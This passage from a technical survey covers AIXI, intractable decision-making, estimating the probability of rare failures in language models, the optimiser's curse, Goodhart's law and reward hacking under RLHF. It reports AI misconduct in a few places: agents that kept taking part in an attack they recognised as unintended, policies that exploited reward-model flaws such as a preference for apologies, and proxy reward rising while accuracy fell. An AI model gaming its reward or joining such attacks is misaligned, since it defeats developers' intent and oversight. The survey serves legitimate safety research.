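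An obvious repair is to treat actions as part of the data and apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match. Normalising the prior fixes this, and the predictor then learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable and were chosen for that purpose, so it is unknown whether an agent using the unnormalised prior would ever produce one.

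A more thorough repair uses reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can belong to its own class of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds embedded Bayesian agents using reflective oracles and a related construction. Because at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, Wyeth and Hutter think the approach also suggests a way to approximate AIXI. But its agents still have unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such a theory would treat a self-improving agent.

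### What might carry over to trained systems

Some researchers who use AIXI to study AI safety accept that its theorems hold for real systems at best asymptotically. They hope to transfer guarantees that hold regardless of constant factors, but doubt that this will work for guarantees about learning human values, where small errors could matter a great deal. They also argue that AIXI resembles current practice, in which developers first train a general predictor and then train it further on rewards.

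By their own standard, the regret bound for prediction is a good candidate, although Li and Teng's results show how much it weakens in rare environments when a network only approximates the ideal predictor. AIXI's reward is a poor candidate, since a factor of 200 in the prior was enough to make AIXI do nothing forever. A safety argument that relies on AIXI choosing good actions therefore needs an extra assumption about the prior or the environment.

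Critics raise a separate objection about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system has the goal that its developers rewarded. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so this problem does not arise in theorems about it. One reply is that if a system is trained on rewards across very many tasks, its pursuit of reward should carry over to new situations along with its abilities. On this view, a change of date that could switch the system's goal should also damage its abilities. This reply is only partly convincing. False beliefs about a task tend to lower reward, so training works against them, but a different goal does not lower reward if it leads to the same actions as reward-seeking throughout training.

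Defenders also point out that AIXI has to learn what produces its rewards. Under a bad prior, it could keep believing a false theory about this and behave much like a system with the wrong goal. The framework can therefore describe a similar failure, but one caused by a mistaken belief about reward. A network that doesn't pursue reward at all falls outside AIXI's definition.

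## Expected utility when it cannot be computed exactly

Even without a universal prior like AIXI's, an agent that knows exactly what it wants may be unable to work out which action is best. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and u(o) is how much o is worth. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2, getting wet costs 100, and an umbrella costs 15. Going without has an expected utility of −20 and buying the umbrella has −15, so the agent should buy it.

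This sum is over only two outcomes, but if the outcome depended on 100 yes-or-no facts, the sum would have about 10^30 terms. An agent that acts more than once also has to choose a policy, which gives an action for every possible history of observations. With two actions, two possible observations per step and five steps, the agent must choose an action at each of 31 histories, so there are 2^31, or about two billion, policies. With ten steps there are about 10^308 policies. Brute force therefore soon becomes infeasible, but a cleverer method might avoid most of the work. Complexity theorists have worked out when such methods are likely to exist.

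### Inference in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write down the probabilities. Each variable has a few parents, and a table gives its probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each needs at most 400 numbers. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given the observed values of others.

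Gregory Cooper showed in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* that inference algorithms can also solve decision problems. One way is to rescale utilities to between 0 and 1 and add a variable that is "yes" with probability equal to the rescaled utility. The probability of "yes" given an action is then the action's rescaled expected utility. In the umbrella example, this probability is 0.85 with the umbrella and 0.80 without.

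Cooper also proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. This is because a network can encode a satisfiability problem such as 3-SAT, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Each of the formula's n variables becomes a fair coin flip, each clause becomes a node, and a final node is "yes" if every clause is true. The probability of a final "yes" is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, so computing it exactly also counts those assignments, which is #P-hard. The theorem covers the worst case over arbitrary networks. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that some classes of network have faster algorithms. Networks with only one path between any two variables are an example.

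Whether approximation is easier depends on what kind of error is acceptable and on whether there are observations. Without observations, one can estimate any probability by simulating the network from parents to children and counting how often the event occurs. About 18,400 simulations give an estimate within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many variables there are. Estimating a probability to within a constant factor is harder. A 100-variable formula gives a probability of about 8 × 10^(−31) if exactly one assignment satisfies it and 0 if none does, and a method with bounded relative error would have to distinguish the two. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (2021) proves that estimating to within a constant factor is hard even if no variable has more than two parents.

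Observations make even the absolute error hard to control. A simulator has to discard every run that disagrees with what the agent has seen, and if the observations had a probability of one in a billion, it discards nearly all of them. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities is NP-hard in general. A textbook chapter, *Probabilistic Inference*, states the condition precisely: the result holds for any absolute error below 0.5. An argument for this uses the same 3-SAT network:

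1. Treat the formula's being true as an observation, and estimate the probability that its first variable is true.
2. If the estimate is above one half, set that variable to true, and otherwise set it to false. If only one value is compatible with a satisfying assignment, its probability is 1, so an estimate with an error below 0.5 picks it.
3. Add this value to the observations and continue with the next variable.
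4. At the end, check the assignment. If the formula has any satisfying assignment, this procedure finds one.

*Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) notes that the exact problem belongs to the same complexity class with or without observations. The two cases therefore differ only when one approximates.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, traced the difficulty to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If a network may contain these, approximation is NP-hard even with one observation. Otherwise, their randomised algorithm gives an approximation with a small relative error. As Huggins explains the condition, no value of a variable may be vastly more probable under some settings of its parents than under others. This allows rare events, such as a fire whose probability stays between 0.0001 and 0.0004 whatever its parents'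 values, because the ratio is at most 4. The difficulty comes from nearly deterministic rules, which is a problem for modelling software with these networks.

### Planning with partial observation

An agent that always sees the current state can plan backwards. It finds the best action for each state at the last step, then uses those values for the step before. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, it evaluates 500,000 combinations instead of listing policies. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning of this kind takes time polynomial in the number of states. (If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, the number of states is itself about 10^30.)

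If the agent sees only clues to the state, its best action can depend on its whole history. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, and theorists believe its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

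Removing the limit on steps makes the problem harder. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The problem remains undecidable even with a margin of error. If later rewards count for less, the best value can be computed to any accuracy, but doing so is still intractable. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and each step counts 10% less than the one before. Everything after the first 88 steps then adds less than 0.001, so an agent can ignore it and still approximate the best value. But a plan for 88 steps with two possible observations at each step has about 10^26 decision points.

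Even with unlimited computation, a person and an AI could need a very large number of messages to agree on an expected value. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that two fully rational agents with different priors can come close to agreement, using a number of messages that grows in proportion to the number of task states. A task with thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states. Aaronson had earlier proved that the number of messages does not depend on the number of states if the agents start with the same prior, so the growth comes from reconciling different priors.

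### The problem of the second best

When an agent can't meet the ideal, trying to meet as many of the ideal's conditions as possible can backfire. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy cannot meet one condition for an optimum, meeting more of the others may leave it worse off.

The same thing happens with the umbrella, which costs 15. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.2 and getting wet is a loss of 100, but the agent believes these figures are 0.4 and 50. The errors cancel, so the agent calculates the correct expected loss of 20 and rightly buys the umbrella. If someone corrects only the probability, the agent calculates 0.2 × 50 = 10 and goes without, which raises its true expected loss from 15 to 20. Correcting only the loss from getting wet does no harm at this price, but it would if the umbrella cost 30. The agent would then calculate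 0.4 × 100 = 40 and pay 30 to avoid an expected loss of 20.

Gradually correcting beliefs about both probability and payoff can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose an agent believes a gamble has a 0.9 chance of paying 10, when it really has a 0.1 chance of paying 90. The expected payoff is 9 either way, so the agent rightly refuses to buy the gamble for 15. Halfway to the truth, it believes the gamble has a 0.5 chance of paying 50, calculates an expected payoff of 25, and wrongly buys, even though both beliefs are now more accurate. The rule that an agent loses at most 2ε requires its estimates of *expected utility* to be within ε of the truth, and more accurate beliefs about probability and payoff may not make those estimates more accurate.

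Philosophers disagree about what this means for ideal norms. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2021), Jennifer Carr defends studying these norms by distinguishing them from norms that most people can satisfy. On this view, a standard can be correct for evaluating beliefs even if it is poor advice for a limited agent. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that getting closer to the ideal is beneficial if done in the right way. For example, if someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain, their total squared error is 0.52 whatever the weather. Lowering both probabilities to 0.55 reduces the error to 0.505, and lowering both to 0.5 reduces it to 0.5. But greater accuracy does not always lead to better decisions, since the umbrella agent's corrected probability was also more accurate and led to the worse choice.

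Researchers who study resource rationality, such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, replace the ideal with the method that gives the best results after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. Suppose a correct choice between two options is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, each simulation carries a penalty of 1, and a simulation favours the better option 70% of the time. A random guess is worth 5 on average. Relying on one simulation is worth 7 − 1 = 6, and taking a majority vote of three is worth 7.84 − 3 = 4.84, so a single simulation is the best of the three methods. Finding the best method overall is an optimisation problem, often harder than the original. A designer can still compare a few methods on typical problems, but the comparison is unreliable if most of the expected utility depends on an event too rare to show up in them.

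### Rare disasters

If failures occur independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Ten thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.0003. If each use of the system gains 1 unit of utility and a failure loses a million, this bound still allows an expected loss of 300 per use. Getting the possible loss below 1 would take more than about three million trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use.

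Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed. It draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the failure is more common, and weights each result to correct for the change. Suppose one in ten of the new inputs causes a failure, and each of these was 100,000 times rarer under the original distribution. The estimate is then 0.1 × 10^(−5), or one in a million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small transformers by estimating how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and used tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have produced no examples of the token.

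Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need to find any failing inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations this way. The method assumes the two parts are independent, although the split only makes them uncorrelated. Both importance samplers beat QLD, which beat a simpler method that extrapolates from a bell curve.

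Importance sampling depends on searching for inputs that produce a given output, and this search is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random immediately gives that hash a probability of 2^(−256).

The ranking of the methods has not held up well. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, which nobody could make in practice. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

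Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a million, for example, can be split into six stages, each with a probability of 1/10 given the one before. Their method samples activations from a fitted distribution, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. Under a roughly symmetric penalty, it did better than the other methods on two of the models and about tied with QLD on the third. QLD did best when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, for example, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The best proxy for a probability therefore depends on the utilities, and an agent that fears disasters may reasonably prefer the less accurate one.

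Later researchers have moved beyond single tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues, who steer a model's activations to make harmful answers common, then reweight those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to estimate the risk over the much larger number of queries in deployment.

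### Estimates from a model's structure

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures by analysing a network instead of sampling from it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe once by sampling would take about 10^18 trials, but three million trials are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the estimates.

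The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If a shared cause with a probability of one in a billion triggers all three, the true probability is at least 10^(−9), a billion times the estimate. ARC works on the belief that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a structural reason that someone could give the estimator. This conjecture doesn't provide an error bound until someone has found the reason.

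ARC's clearest success came in May 2026, on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe each layer's activations by their averages, correlations and, if needed, further numbers that capture departures from a bell curve. They calculate how the weights transform these numbers from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. They prove that, for networks with fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, and for a small enough target error, this takes less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

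They also tested it on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed under 30% even for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695. For probabilities that small, sampling with the same computation has a higher mean squared error than always answering zero.

The theorem limits the error on average over random weights, so an estimate for one particular network can still be far off. Trained networks have no such guarantee, because training puts structure into the weights that the method ignores, so for deployed language models these estimates are proxies. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to record this structure as it forms during training, because the finished weights may not reveal it. Most cryptographers believe that someone can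 scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

### When no hypothesis is true

All these methods assume that the agent's model of the world, or at least one of its hypotheses, is correct. An agent can rarely rely on this when its world contains other agents as complex as itself. If Alice learns by considering every strategy in some class, the strategy she then follows may lie outside that class. Bob, who uses the same class to predict her, would then have no correct hypothesis.

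A common response is to drop all assumptions about the environment and try to do as well as the best strategy in a given class. Learning theorists call a guarantee of this kind agnostic, and achieving it can take a lot of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) cites natural problems in which learning is easy if some hypothesis is true and intractable without that assumption.

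Kosoy and Pathak use hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. A hypothesis might be that the chance of rain each day is between 0.1 and 0.4, and an adversary may pick any value in that range. The learner doesn't know at first which hypothesis is true. Its target is the best reward that someone who did know could guarantee in the worst case. With the original costs, going without an umbrella has a worst-case expected loss of 40, so the target is the reward from buying one for 15 every day.

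In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the result. In a special case with linear rewards and linear constraints, one learning algorithm runs in polynomial time. Its total shortfall from the target after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The special case applies only when the possible outcomes form a ball. The problem becomes NP-hard if they form a simplex, such as the set of all ways to divide a probability of 1 among several results. It also becomes hard if the options form a general shape with flat sides. In these cases, even a learner that already knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best option. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is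 still hard.

This measure of shortfall leaves out a drawback of robustness. If the chance of rain is always 0.1, the learner that buys an umbrella every day pays 15 to avoid an expected loss of 10, yet its recorded shortfall is zero. The guarantee also requires one of the partial hypotheses to be true, so a guarantee based on 0.1 to 0.4 no longer holds if the chance of rain rises to 0.6. A wider range covers more possibilities, but an agent that allows every probability from 0 to 1 will buy the umbrella at any price below 100.

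## Choosing the option with the highest estimated value

An agent that cannot compute expected utility exactly can estimate it for each option and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high, because a positive error makes an option more likely to be chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a correction.

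### The size of the disappointment

If ten options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. The chosen option therefore looks 1.54 better than it is, on average. If F(x) is the chance that one estimate lies below x, the chance that the highest of n estimates does is F(x)^n. The mean of this distribution is 0.85 for three options, 3.24 for 1,000 and about 4.9 for a million.

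*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that the curse doesn't require normally distributed errors or equally good options. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, so A's average overestimate is at least zero.

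The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, it averages 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper. For options worth −3, 0 and 3, the average falls to 0.07, and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. Errors shared by all the options also do less harm. If an analyst overrates every oil field by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

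### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. If true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and errors have variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = m + (estimate − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

With m = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the correction halves every estimate. The highest of 1,000 estimates averages 4.6 before correction, and the option with that estimate is worth 2.3 on average. Choosing it is still a good idea, since a random option is worth 0 on average, but the agent should expect 2.3. The corrected value is the average true value of options with that estimate. The choice depends only on the estimates, so it adds no further bias.

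When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice. Suppose true values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 60 with an error of about 2 becomes 59.6, but an estimate of 70 with an error of about 20 becomes 54.

Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* object that the corrected numbers are just new estimates, so the agent may still overestimate the option it chooses. It does if the prior or the noise level is wrong. In the example with 1,000 options, an agent that thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers an estimate of 4.6 only to 3.7, which is still 1.4 too high.

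Statisticians can learn the prior from the options with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) mentions a second paper that took this approach a year after Smith and Winkler's. But the spread of the estimates reveals only the sum τ² + σ². Separating the two requires measuring the noise, for instance by estimating the same option several times. That works if each estimate has an independent error. If a scoring program overrates every answer containing an apology, it will repeat the same error each time, and the noise will seem smaller than it is.

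### Leaving the range where the estimate worked

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this. The optimiser's curse is the mechanism it calls regressional, in which selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and recommends using Bayes' rule to correct for this.

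In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the ideal quantity no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may track storm damage accurately until the wind exceeds its design limit, then read too low. Records from ordinary days don't show this error, so a correction fitted to them will fail too.

Causal failures come from acting on the proxy directly. Better answers may tend to be longer because they contain more information, but adding words to an answer doesn't add information. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this example and predicts that training on length as a proxy would produce longer answers of the same quality.

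Adversarial failures require another agent that manipulates the proxy. The same 2022 paper studied models that could not do this, and warned that its results might not extend to models that could. Newer systems have at least knowingly departed from what people intended. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR into an attack by OpenAI agents on the platform Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unintended but continued to take part.

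### When harder optimisation still helps

Theorists often write the proxy as utility plus an error, keep only the options whose proxy exceeds a threshold, and ask what happens to the average utility of those options as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, solve the case where utility and error together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Let a be the variance of utility, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. At a high threshold m, the average utility of the selected options is about

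m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They state this for a > b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. But a + c is the covariance of utility and proxy, so any positive correlation between the two is enough. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy lowers utility by a quarter of a point on average, but the correlation is also negative among ordinary options, so testing those would reveal the problem. With normal distributions, then, optimising harder does not reverse the relationship between proxy and utility seen in typical cases.

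Other distributions lack this property, and the heaviness of the error's tail matters most. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential function e^(−kx) with k > 0.

| Error | Average utility of selected options as the threshold rises | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, as is utility, with proxy and utility positively correlated | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
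| Independent of utility, with a tail lighter than any exponential | Rises without limit, if utility has no upper bound | Kwa and colleagues |
| Independent and exponential, with utility spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Independent, with a much heavier tail than utility | Falls back to the average before selection | Kwa and colleagues |
| Heavy-tailed, with the largest errors where utility is low | Falls to the minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

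The results on independent errors in the second and fourth rows come from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). When the error has the heavier tail, an extreme proxy score nearly always comes from an extreme error and an ordinary utility, so selecting on the proxy is no better than picking at random. In the last row's example, selecting on the proxy is worse than picking at random. In one version, average utility is 1 before selection and about 0.0025 among options whose proxy exceeds 20.

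El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn the tail condition into a rough limit on how selective to be. Let ρ be the correlation between utility and the proxy, including its error, before any selection. If the error is independent of utility and follows a power law, choosing a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive.

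With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half of the options, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With a bell-shaped error and a correlation of 0.99, by contrast, the proxy stays informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion options.

Even when the error has light tails, choosing the options with the highest estimates can fail if the size of the error depends on utility. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error is zero for very good and very bad options but has a standard deviation of 2 for those with utility between −1 and 1. The estimate is right on average at every level of utility. At high thresholds, though, nearly all the selected options come from this middle range, so their utility is at most 1, although much better options exist.

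### Heavy tails and the penalty for divergence

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training then maximises

average reward − β · D(π‖π₀).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model π from the base model π₀, the sum of π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over all answers x. The penalty is meant to keep the trained model's answers among those that the reward model can score reliably.

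Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails for heavy-tailed rewards. If the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target within that divergence. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a high reward t, and raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, where c is fixed. Scale the other probabilities down evenly.
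2. A probability of c/t multiplied by a reward of at least t adds at least about c to the average.
3. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the high-scoring answers became more common. Under a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the base model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the average reward rises by about 15 with a divergence of 0.22 bits. With t = 1,000,000, it rises by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0004 bits. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, any policy that raised the average by even 10 would need a divergence of at least about 11 bits.

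The policy in the proof behaves like the base model except on very rare occasions, so average utility hardly changes if utility is light-tailed. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which may still raise utility. They also prove that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, the average utility of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

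To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of random or model-written texts looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-scoring texts, but a policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from its base by about 19 bits and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Since reward models do fail under heavy optimisation, they suspect that the cause is dependence between error and utility.

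### Proxies that leave something out

Such dependence can arise when a proxy omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which utility depends on several attributes that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. Its example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

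Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16, and optimises only revenue and engagement. At first it gives up a little diversity and well-being for large gains in the other two, and utility reaches 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the others are at 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

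Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that going too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the example is limited because attributes cannot fall below 0.

Regularly updating the proxy can prevent the loss. At each update, the designers include only the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and they stop when no attribute adds more than the others. In the example, they would stop at 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state. This method is guaranteed to work if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Holding the omitted attributes fixed also prevents the loss, but in the example, fixing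 them at 7 and 7 would leave no resources for any improvement.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when one reward function can safely replace another. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from some policy to another increases the value under one function and decreases it under the other. For example, suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean or skip each room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2).

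Even the safer proxy fails when policies can be randomised. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

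*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition of unhackability too restrictive, and for most purposes it is. A proxy within ε of the true reward for every policy is usually hackable, yet the policy it ranks highest has a true reward at most 2ε below the best available. The definition is easier to satisfy over a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable over a set of two policies, the proxy's own optimum and a reference policy. The proof doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way to that optimum.

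### Over-optimisation in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared a proxy reward model with a "gold" score that stood in for people's true preferences. According to Großmann, optimising the proxy more strongly first raised the gold score and then lowered it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the two scores grew predictably with the amount of optimisation.

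The same survey reports similar declines in later experiments with direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained a policy against them. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model will perform once a policy is trained against it.

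*Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal-reasoning model through training:

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the logged divergence from the base model was only about 0.007, so a limit on divergence would have had to be very tight to prevent the decline.

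The flaw can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologetic answers highly. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

### Limits on optimisation

A divergence penalty relies on the reward model's errors being light-tailed and roughly independent of utility, at least near the base model. Designers can make any reward light-tailed by capping it, but the cap can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The penalty also preserves the base model's faults by keeping the trained model close to it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the penalty discourages a model from exploring preferences that its training data under-represent.

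A quantilizer, proposed by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, limits optimisation more directly. It ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by estimated utility and samples at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm rises by at most the same factor, however wrong the estimates are. If q is 1% and an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's action has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

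In the earlier example with equal variances, sampling from the top 1% yields an average true value of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000, so the loss is modest. But the method assumes that the base distribution is safe enough. Checking this requires estimating the probability of a rare event, and even if disasters occur only at the permitted rate, 10,000 uses could still cause one on average. The bound also limits harm without guaranteeing any benefit, so if heavy-tailed errors dominate the top 1%, the quantilizer may do no better than the base distribution.

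Early stopping ends training when a trusted measure of utility starts to fall. It assumes that such a measure exists and that the fall is gradual, but Skalse and colleagues cite cases where true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also reintroduces the optimiser's curse. With 84 test cases and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points. If ten equally good checkpoints were each tested on different cases, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by about 8 points. The error would be somewhat smaller if they shared test cases.

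A pessimistic agent chooses the option with the highest lower bound on its value instead of the highest estimated value. If every bound holds, the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The agent therefore loses, compared with choosing the best option, at most the gap between that option's true value and its lower bound, however uncertain the other estimates are.

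The bounds have to hold for all options at once. If each has a 5% chance of being too high, about 50 out of 1,000 will be, and choosing the option with the highest bound favours those. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, subtracting 3.9 standard deviations instead of 1.6 reduces the chance that any of the 1,000 bounds is too high to 5%. Researchers can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. But *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors. If they all score apologies too highly, their scores will agree and the lower bound will also be too high.

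## Attributing an output to its causes

When a reward model gives an answer a high score, developers may want to know whether an apology in the answer caused it. Researchers can pose such questions exactly in two ways. They can use the theory of actual causation to determine whether a particular event caused an outcome, or the Shapley value to divide a numerical output among the features of the input.

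### Two sufficient causes

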